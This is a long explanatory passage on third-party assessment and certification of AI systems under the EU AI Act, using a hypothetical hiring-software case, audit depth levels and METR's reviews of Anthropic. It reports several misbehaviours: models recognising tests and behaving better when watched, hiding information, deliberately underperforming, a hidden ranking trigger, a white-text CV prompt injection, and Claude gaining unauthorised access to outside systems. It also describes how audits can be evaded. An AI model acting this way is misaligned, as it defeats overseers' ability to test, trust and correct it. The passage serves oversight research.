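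On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the *Official Journal* had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard under the Act, according to the Spanish trade report *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* from Ingenieros.es. The standard covers quality management for high-risk AI, which is a separate duty under the Act. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how the company works, so Veldkamp can't use it to decide what shortlisting ratio is good enough. A company that wants the presumption for accuracy, robustness or data quality needs a cited standard on that subject and should check the *Official Journal* itself for one.

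A 2026 amendment postponed the main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, to 2 December 2027, and those for another group of high-risk systems to August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

The delay also leaves time to argue over who sets the thresholds. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards organisations do this work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). If a committee eventually sets a threshold for bias, it will make a political choice, and the people affected have good reason to want to see how it was made.

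### How many clean trials it takes

Some hazards require a very low failure rate. Suppose a scheme covers a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines, and a failure is an answer that could seriously harm someone. If the tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, how high could the true failure rate still be?

If the true rate is *p*, the chance that one trial goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

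(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the failure rate could still be 1 in 100. To certify a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean trials.

If an expert takes two minutes to judge each answer, 30,000 answers take 1,000 hours, about half a year's work for one person, which a large company can afford. But if patients use the chatbot ten million times a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 still allows 1,000 seriously harmful answers daily. To lower the bound to one a day, the tester would need 30 million answers with none seriously harmful, and a million hours of expert time. Automated grading would be cheaper, but the grader's error rate would have to be far below the rate it is measuring.

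A rule that allows no failures also makes it hard for good products to pass. The next table shows how often chatbots of different quality would complete 30,000 trials without a failure.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean run | Failures per day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% | 10 |

A chatbot ten times better than the requirement would therefore fail the test about one time in four. The scheme owner can lower that risk by allowing one failure, but the test then needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

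Repeated attempts cause the opposite problem. A chatbot that really fails once in 10,000 uses has only a 5% chance of passing, but a supplier who submits 20 versions of that quality has a 64% chance that at least one passes. Something similar has happened on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on a popular chatbot ranking before releasing Llama 4. A scheme should make suppliers register every attempt, and the certificate should state how many there were.

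A test of 30,000 trials may also contain fewer independent ones. If the tester writes 300 questions and has a program reword each one 100 times, the chatbot may handle all 100 versions of a question the same way. In the worst case, the test contains only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100.

### When a test sample stops resembling use

The calculation works only if the trials resemble real use, which they often don't when other people use and attack the software.

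Attackers choose their inputs deliberately. An applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV telling the language model to rank it first. If none of Norcert's 2,000 test applications contained the trick, the test doesn't show how the software handles it. Once somebody posts the trick online, hundreds of applicants may use it in a week. For attacks, it is more useful to measure how much skill, time and money it takes to make the system fail, which a tester does by having capable people try. The result depends on who tried and for how long, so a certificate should state both.

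Even without an attack, the failure rate could change while the software stayed the same. The hospital might begin ranking applications from doctors, or applicants might start writing their CVs with AI, making the CVs sound alike. The scheme owner can partly address this by tying the certificate to a described use and requiring the supplier to compare incoming applications with the test sample.

A newer difficulty is that some models can tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

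Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, studied covert actions, such as a model secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. They reported that the models' written reasoning often mentioned being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning to make the models more aware of a test, covert actions became rarer, and making the models less aware had the opposite effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, said it was becoming more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

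If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, then 30,000 clean trials show only how it behaves when it recognises one. More trials of the same kind won't help, because the sample is biased. The problem is greater when the test is easier to recognise. A ranking model that receives old applications through Veldkamp's ordinary interface has few clues that it is being tested, while an agent placed in a made-up company where the safe has been left unlocked has many. Testers can replay real traffic or watch the system in use, but a model good enough at spotting tests may spot these too. Finding no sign that the model noticed is limited evidence that it didn't, because it can suspect a test without writing that down.

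### Trials on real systems

A few teams have tried assessment schemes on real systems, and their reports show who ended up supplying the missing thresholds.

Autischer and colleagues worked on the emotion-recognition software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's face and the film changes in response. They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes an earlier trial of the same catalogue, in which the researchers could record the original software's faults but not fix them because nobody was maintaining it any more. For the new trial they rebuilt the software, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

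Testing showed that the software was barely separating one emotion from another, which the documented accuracy figures had not revealed. The rebuilt baseline chose the right emotion out of four about 54% of the time, but its confidence in its answers averaged about 27%, when an even split between the four would be 25%. Autischer and colleagues then enlarged the model, added training images and labelled the faces by sex, race and age group, which made a fairness test possible for the first time.

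The improved version reached 68.19% accuracy, above the minimum of 60%, and the researchers concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. They didn't explain why 60% was enough. Their conclusion about fairness has weaker support. Accuracy differed by 7.85 percentage points between the best- and worst-served racial groups, which they called acceptable without having stated a limit. Accuracy was only 45.61% for people aged 70 and over. They didn't fix this because they couldn't find more training images and older people weren't the installation's main audience, but said it would have to be fixed before certification for other uses.

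Confidence rose to 78.7%, which they counted as an improvement. But a model that is 79% confident and 68% accurate is overconfident, and a requirement that only rewarded higher confidence would miss this. A better requirement would limit the gap between confidence and accuracy.

This was a self-assessment, and it covered only two of the six areas for lack of time. The developers improved the system, set the limits and judged the result. The catalogue clearly worked as a way of finding faults, but if it were used for certification, the applicant would set the numbers that decide the outcome.

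In the Canadian pilot with ATB Financial, an outside scheme owner made those choices. The Responsible AI Institute (RAI Institute), a non-profit membership organisation, assessed one of the bank's products, while EY assessed its management system. The product was Next Best Conversation, a recommender that suggests to staff what to discuss with a customer. RAI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* describes the steps. The institute first adapted its scheme to the product, using the bank's documents and advice from subject experts. It then sent the bank its questions, reviewed the answers and supporting documents, and scored them. The company Fairly AI helped test controls that needed extra expertise. The recommender received a provisional certificate.

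The institute removed or changed around five of the scheme's roughly 100 questions, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024). That suggests the questions were in decent shape, but the numerical requirements needed more work. The institute had to calibrate the acceptable ranges for performance measures, and it adjusted the required scores because the recommender was a low-risk system with little freedom to act. Adjusting for risk is reasonable, but a scheme should set the adjustment before it sees the applicant's evidence, so nobody can fit the pass mark to the product. Neither account gives the required scores or the recommender's measured performance, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the certificate was. ATB was also a member of the institute, and the institute had helped build up the bank's responsible AI practice.

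The other half of the pilot was better designed than most because ATB completed the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores risks and mitigations, both before and after working through the draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Its mitigation score rose, but with one company, no comparison group and a questionnaire as the measure, the increase may reflect better paperwork as much as safer AI. ATB and EY both found it hardest to establish that the bank had a complete list of its models, because AI also came in through outside suppliers and ordinary business software. The Standards Council of Canada also reports that participants had trouble with basic words such as "bias" and "organization".

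The journal article *Context-specific certification of AI systems* uses a pilot in the financial industry to argue for certifying individual systems until legislation catches up. That argument is stronger if the certification scheme's operators publish their pass marks, since lawmakers could then learn from them. In another financial trial, now finished in Luxembourg, the public research institute LIST (2026) and the bank BIL spent nine months evaluating conversational AI for fairness, robustness and service quality.

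*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) uses grades instead of pass and fail. The assessor interviews everyone from executives to end users, collects data, code and documents, and fills in a maturity matrix. Each row covers one topic at one stage of the system's life, with separate grades for the process and the outcome. The grades run from "lagging" through "basic" and "intermediate" to "industry-leading", and the assessor combines them into an overall grade.

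The researchers tried it on a large company's retired document-tagging tool and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, and found problems that a laboratory test would have missed. A participant in one of the projects described "building something that no one was asking for". Managers had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI. One end user of the housing tool wanted to know how it would affect people and had no way to find out.

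However, Kim and colleagues collected no data on the outcomes of either system, such as model performance, so the pilots tested only half of the method. Much of the matrix depends on small differences in wording. A system that "mostly fits" the organisation's business model is intermediate, while one that "somewhat fits" is basic. Three of the six outside experts consulted thought that errors could arise from assessors' differing skills or judgements, among other causes, but no second team graded the same systems to check. One expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for such an assessment. I expect that to change only when customers or regulators ask for one.

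### Certify a number or certify an argument

One response is to certify only what assessors can measure now. Norcert could certify only that version 4.3 met a stated shortlisting ratio on 2,000 nursing applications, a result that a confident presentation can't change. Another laboratory could repeat the test, Veldkamp could appeal against an error, and the hospital could compare the result with a competitor's.

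But certificates would then cover whatever is easy to measure, and buyers would still read them as statements about safety, however carefully the assessor worded them. Suppliers would focus on the measured properties. The certificates would leave out most of the worst hazards, because these are too rare for a test of 30,000 trials or because they depend on attackers and on how people use the system.

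The alternative is a safety case, which Britain's Ministry of Defence has long required for military equipment. Its Defence Standard 00-56 describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer writes the argument and an expert judges whether it holds. In the ISO vocabulary this is close to inspection, and ISO/IEC's draft allows for it because a specified requirement can be general under that draft.

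Veldkamp's main claim might be that its software will not keep qualified older nurses from getting interviews at this hospital. To support this, it would make smaller claims that the shortlisting ratio is high enough, that a recruiter reads every application, and that monthly checks would catch a change for the worse. Each claim needs its own evidence. The expert then looks for the weakest one, which is probably the claim about recruiters. If the hospital's records show that recruiters spend four seconds on each low-ranked application, the argument fails, even though the software passed its test.

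*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer can make about the most capable AI models: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it could cause one but is trustworthy enough not to, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. If a model can recognise when it is being tested, this most directly weakens the argument from trustworthiness, which relies mainly on good behaviour in tests. It can also weaken the argument from inability, if the model deliberately underperforms. The argument from controls is less affected, provided that testers assume the model is trying to get past them.

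Safety cases have failed badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, after its safety case had missed the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people preparing the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, which made the work a paperwork exercise. He also criticised the independent adviser that should have caught the errors. AI developers are at least as likely to assume that their own products are safe, and an expert who reads only the developer's argument will tend to see only the hazards that the developer saw.

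A scheme owner can reduce that risk by writing a decision rule for arguments too. The owner can list hazards that every case must address, pay a second expert to challenge the argument, and refuse a certificate while any serious objection remains unanswered. The owner can also specify in advance which findings would void the certificate. If two experts still disagree, the scheme owner should publish the disagreement rather than average their judgments.

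For a product like Veldkamp's, I think the better scheme uses numbers wherever a test can supply them, plus a short argument connecting those numbers to the nurses. For a rare catastrophe caused by a highly capable model, no feasible number of trials would be enough, so an assessor can only judge an argument or decline to certify. In either case, the certificate should report test results separately from judgments about the argument. The hospital could then read that the shortlisting ratio was 0.92, with a lower bound of 0.82, and that one of two experts doubted whether recruiters would read every application.

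## How deep the assessment goes and how long its result holds

Suppose two assessors examine the same AI developer, and both report that they found no serious safety fault. The first spent three weeks sending questions to the model and reading documents the developer had picked. The second spent a year inside the developer, with access to its logs, its staff and the model's inner workings. Both assessors are honest and competent, but the second report is much stronger evidence because the second assessor was more likely to find a fault if there was one.

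A short calculation shows the size of the difference. Let *p* be the chance, before any assessment, that a serious fault exists, and *d* the chance that the assessor finds it if it does. After a clean report, the chance that a fault exists anyway is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose one such company in five has a serious fault, which the first assessor would find 30% of the time and the second 90%. A clean report from the first assessor lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 15%, while one from the second lowers it to about 2%. In practice nobody knows *d*, so assessors need some other way to tell readers how thorough they were.

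### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. Each level indicates how much access, evidence and scepticism the auditor's conclusion is based on. The Common Criteria, an older system for certifying the security of computer products, also grades evaluations by depth.

At level 1, limited assurance, a small team examines one system, typically for a few weeks. The auditors have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but can't look inside the model. They can compare several versions of the model and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They also interview key staff and read a limited set of internal documents. For everything else, including how the company trained the model and whether it has other models, they rely on the company's written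 assurances. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, but it can miss abilities that take skill to bring out, policies that staff ignore, and anything the company hides.

A level 2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and covers one or more systems along with the company's wider safety practices. The auditors get grey-box access, a partial view of the model's internals. They can inspect samples of the training logs, records of how the company decided on a release, and its use of computing power. They rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the model they are examining is the one customers use. They still assume that the samples are typical and that nobody is deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run or a well-organised fraud.

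A level 3 (high assurance) assessment covers the whole company. A lead auditor stays for several years with white-box access (full access to the models' internals) and may examine any system or decision. Automated monitoring detects changes as they happen. The auditors assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Compromised monitoring tools, tampered chips or collusion among several parties could still mislead them.

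At Level 4, very high assurance, assessors assume that the company is well funded and actively trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections and destructively test sample chips for tampering. Any alteration of the logs can be detected, and employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. Assessors take almost nothing on the company's word. An evasion technique that nobody has thought of could still go undetected, as could an unknown flaw in the cryptography that protects the logs. Brundage and colleagues envision using this level to check, for example, that the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

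Levels 1 and 2 are better at catching mistakes than lies, but they can miss mistakes too. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The search missed a set of transcripts, and staff noticed the gap in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that those transcripts contained a fourth incident. An assessor who had accepted the July count would have repeated the error in good faith. Assessors therefore have reason to ask for the raw records even when the company seems trustworthy.

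### What is feasible, and what access costs

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They called their cost estimates loose and very uncertain, and their dates for levels 3 and 4 depend on large investments soon.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
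|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Perhaps several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Perhaps several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Level 3 is out of reach partly because it depends on compute accounting, a full record of what the company's chips have been doing. Without this record, auditors can't tell whether the company trained a model it never mentioned. Keeping the record reliably is technically hard. Level 4 also needs hardware that can prove what it ran. Both levels need institutions that the AI industry hasn't set up yet, including a body that inspects the audits themselves.

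Deep access also creates a security risk, because thieves can target any auditor who can copy the model. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, as advisers do when one company is buying another. A secure test environment can stop auditors from taking the model away and stop the company from watching the tests and training the model to pass them. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in production. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

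When a company licenses its language model, as Veldkamp does, the model's developer controls much of the assessor's access. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model too. That is too strict for a narrow claim, such as one about the whole system's shortlisting ratio, which Norcert can measure without seeing inside the model. But Norcert would need the developer's help to rule out a hidden trigger that changes the rankings, because a sample of ordinary applications would probably never set it off.

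### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July, including unreleased ones. One section deals with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic built the section much like a safety case, from eight numbered claims. It argued, for example, that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed. It also listed limitations, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

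Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

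Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In terms of the earlier calculation, they suspected that *d* was small.

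The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring and could not have known it. This is a good argument for giving assessors non-public information, but outsiders cannot check the reviewers' reasoning on that point without seeing the same examples.

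The review most resembles level 1, though only loosely. As at level 1, the reviewers relied on the company's own account for almost everything. Unlike a level 1 auditor, they ran no tests of their own for the review. But they also considered how Anthropic monitors its models in internal use, which an audit of a single product would leave out.

Such a finding couldn't support a certificate that the models are safe, because nobody had written down how low a "low" risk must be. The reviewers also thought the supporting argument was inadequate, which a certification body would normally have to record as a failure. And a certificate would mean little if the applicant could veto a bad result. The review can support a dated opinion, from informed outsiders who had read the internal report, that the July models posed a low risk, mainly because they weren't capable enough to pose a higher one. That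 reason weakens each time Anthropic trains a more capable model.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" this kind of risk is premature. AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Her objection is strong against any certificate that a model is free of misalignment, but weaker against narrower claims, such as that a company ran the tests it described and followed its own release rules. A level 2 auditor could confirm those claims from records.

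METR had already worked with more material than this. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff used internal documents, written answers and interviews. For a review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 argument about AI that automates research did not adequately support its conclusion.

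Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team much deeper, employee-like access. The misalignment review came out five days later, but METR had agreed to do it under the earlier terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined another part of the August report more thoroughly, and its reviewers had the private report and extensive other data. They again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't clearly show what access adds. But a buyer who saw only the shared verdict of "low" would have missed a serious disagreement about how close the danger was.

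Readers don't see all the evidence that the deeper access gave METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR doesn't sell the models, but it makes METR's competence and independence matter more. This access goes beyond level 1 and has much in common with level 2, so the January description of the peak was out of date by the autumn.

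### A yearly audit and a six-week release cycle

A developer that releases an update every six weeks makes about nine releases a year. A yearly audit examines one of them, and customers use the other eight without anyone outside the company having examined them.

The length of the audit makes this worse. A three-week audit that starts on release day takes up half the life of the version it examines. A four-month audit finishes after the developer has replaced that version twice, so the certificate is already out of date when it is issued. The misalignment review appeared 14 weeks after the date Anthropic's report covered, although the reviewers had only a document to read.

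Most updates probably change little, but the risk that at least one invalidates the auditor's conclusion grows with each update. Suppose each update has a 10% chance of doing so. After eight updates, the chance that the conclusion still holds is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The 10% figure is invented, and the conclusion would be much more likely to hold for a developer that only fixes bugs between rare major releases. But a one-year certificate lasts a year however much the developer changes the system.

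A 2021 New York City law requires employers that use automated hiring tools like Veldkamp's to have had them audited for bias within the past year. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), cites the law as an example of a scope apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The yearly interval is a separate weakness, because an employer could rely on one audit while its supplier released eight new versions.

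Different parts of a company change at different speeds, so Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing them at different intervals. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as who may stop a release, once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would prompt its own review. Automated checks would monitor settings and behaviour that can change daily. For Veldkamp, this makes a yearly audit reasonable for the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but much too infrequent for the ranking software.

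### Keeping a certificate current

The simplest remedy is to write the conditions into the certificate. Norcert could state that its result holds only for version 4.2 with the tested settings, and only while a recruiter reads every application. If any of these changed, the certificate would lapse without waiting for its expiry date. Assessors can also date the evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March.

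Conditions like these are little trouble for the assessor but can be a lot of trouble for the holder. Veldkamp might lose its certificate every six weeks and have to explain to customers that nothing was wrong. If Norcert loosened the wording to "version 4.2 and similar versions", the condition would exclude very little. The conditions also work only if someone notices when they are broken. The developer of Veldkamp's language model might alter it without telling Veldkamp, and Norcert cannot see how long the hospital's recruiters spend on each application.

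A scheme can instead list events that require a new assessment, such as a different language model, a new source of data or a serious complaint. EU law takes a similar approach with its concept of "substantial modification". This focuses the assessor's work on the changes that matter, but the cost can still be high. At the level 1 prices above, assessing all nine of a frontier developer's releases would cost between $2.7 million and $5.4 million a year. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues suggest for continuous auditing at the higher levels, so a company that changes its systems this often may get better value from a permanent auditor.

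Triggers are also hard to define. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in an AI system should require a new certificate. The company usually decides whether a trigger has occurred, and it has an incentive to split one large change into several small ones that each fall below the threshold. An incident can't trigger a new assessment until somebody discovers it. The fourth case of unauthorised access by Claude happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August.

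Automated monitoring can catch changes that nobody reported. The simplest form is to run a fixed set of test applications through every release and compare the rankings with those of the certified version. Because the inputs stay the same, even a small shift is easy to see. Once the test exists, repeating it takes little work, but it can't detect changes in the real applicants. A supplier that knows the test applications can also tune the software to them, so Norcert should keep them secret and run the test itself.

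Monitoring real use covers the applicants too, but it detects changes slowly when the numbers are small. Suppose 100 qualified nurses over 50 apply each month, and the certified version shortlists about 28 of them. Chance will often move that count by several in either direction, and occasionally by as many as nine. If an update lowered the shortlisting ratio from 0.92 to 0.80, the average would fall only to 24. Veldkamp would need about six months of data for an even chance of noticing, and would release four more versions in that time. It would also have to keep paying recruiters to judge which applicants are qualified, because it can't rely on the software's own rankings for that.

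Large developers have plenty of data, but their searches can still miss problems. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a scan finds only what its designers thought to look for, and here a Claude model was judging other Claude models. Anyone who relies on such monitoring should ask how often it catches faults that testers plant on purpose.

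The last remedy is to approve changes before they happen, as American regulators do for medical devices. Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might use images from another brand of scanner to retrain its X-ray-reading software, provided that accuracy stays above an agreed figure. Any change outside the plan follows the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

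Norcert could borrow this for Veldkamp's routine updates. The plan might let Veldkamp retrain its scoring rule on new applications, as long as each update passed the age-bias test. Most of the work comes at the start, because Norcert has to judge the test method as well as the product. After that, a six-week release cycle is no longer a problem for expected changes.

A badly written plan could allow the system to get worse even if every update complies with it. If each update may lower the shortlisting ratio by up to 0.02 from the previous version, eight updates could take it from 0.92 to 0.76. The plan should therefore require Veldkamp to compare every update with the version that Norcert certified. Because Veldkamp would test its own updates, Norcert would also need to see the results of failed attempts and repeat some of the tests.

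Pre-approval works best when the developer can predict what a change will do. Anthropic tried something similar for its own models in its 2025 pilot report, arguing that its assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope, as METR notes. But one limitation listed in the August 2026 report is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. An assessor can approve a plan for retraining a scoring rule with some confidence, but approving a new general-purpose model in advance would be rash because its developer may not know what it can do until after training.

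Version 4.3, with its newer language model, should fall outside any such plan. The hospital could then see in a public register that the certificate covers version 4.2 and its routine updates, and that Norcert has not yet assessed 4.3.

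## When the EU AI Act requires an outside assessor

EU law will not require Veldkamp to hire Norcert or any other outside assessor. The AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, and a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. The company that sells hiring software does this assessment itself. The Act requires an outside assessor only for some biometric systems and for AI in certain products, such as many medical devices, that already need outside assessment.

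Article 43 of the Act assigns an assessment procedure to each kind of high-risk system, but the requirements are the same for all of them. Providers, the companies that sell AI systems under their own names, must manage risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, keep automatic logs, give users instructions and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

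No provider has to complete these procedures yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for hiring software and biometric systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Hiring software

Annex III of the Act lists employment among the areas where AI systems are high-risk by default. A provider can avoid this classification if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts files by date. The provider must then document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Veldkamp can't use this exception because its software profiles people.

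Veldkamp therefore follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. Veldkamp verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act, which covers matters such as testing, data management and incident reporting. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the requirements. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match that documentation. No notified body takes part, even if there are no harmonised standards to follow.

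If Veldkamp is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the software. Nobody issues a certificate. Veldkamp still chooses its own pass mark for age bias. A market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products already on sale, could disagree, but probably only after the software had ranked many people.

Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI requires the quality management check only once. It has no equivalent of a notified body's repeated audits.

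The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to hiring software and the other Annex III areas without a new act of Parliament. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act. A shortage of assessors could therefore keep self-assessment in place even if it worked badly.

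### Biometric systems

Suppose a company sells stadiums a system that compares faces in the crowd with photographs of banned fans. The first point of Annex III covers this use, called remote biometric identification, along with systems that use biometric data to infer people's emotions or sort them into categories. Privacy law may still prohibit a stadium from using the system.

If the company has fully applied harmonised standards covering the Act's requirements, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards don't exist or it applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. The Commission can fill a gap in the standards by writing "common specifications", and a company that follows those also keeps the choice. The harmonised standard that the Commission announced in October 2026 covers quality management, which isn't enough to let a provider avoid a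 notified body. Unless the missing standards or specifications arrive before December 2027, every provider of a new system like this one will need an outside assessor.

Under Annex VII, the notified body audits the company's quality management system and examines the AI system's technical documentation. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training and test data. It can ask for more evidence and run its own tests if the company's tests don't convince it. If all other reasonable means fail, it can demand white-box access to the trained model, including its parameters.

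A company that passes the assessment receives an approval of its quality management system and a Union technical documentation assessment certificate for the AI system. If the system fails because of its training data, the company must retrain it before applying again, and the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data. After approval, the notified body audits the company periodically and may retest the system during those audits. The company itself signs the declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking.

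The company can choose its notified body and try another if the first refuses. But notified bodies must tell one another about refusals, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

Two kinds of biometric system are exceptions to the usual procedure. If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Under the 2026 amendment, if a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs outside assessment, the company applies to the Commission, whose AI Office is responsible for the assessment. The Commission then delegates the work to a notified body, which the company pays directly.

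### Medical devices and machines

AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and EU product law must require an outside assessment of that product. AI that stops an infusion pump when a patient's readings suggest an overdose would normally meet both. AI that only helped nurses find a setting in the pump's menu would not, if its failure couldn't endanger anyone.

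The pump's manufacturer follows one of the procedures in the Medical Devices Regulation, and the medical-device notified body adds the AI Act's requirements to its examination, so the AI doesn't need a separate procedure. Depending on the class of device, the manufacturer may be able to choose between an assessment based on its quality management system and one based on a sample of the product. At the end it has a medical-device certificate, one declaration of conformity that covers both laws, and one CE marking.

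The 2026 amendment moved machines almost entirely out of the AI Act, under which they would have followed the same pattern. For example, Article 43 no longer applies to a robot arm whose AI stops it when a worker comes too close. The manufacturer instead follows the Machinery Regulation, which requires outside assessment when a safety function uses machine learning and its behaviour can evolve. The manufacturer can ask the notified body to examine a sample design, examine each machine, or approve a full quality assurance system.

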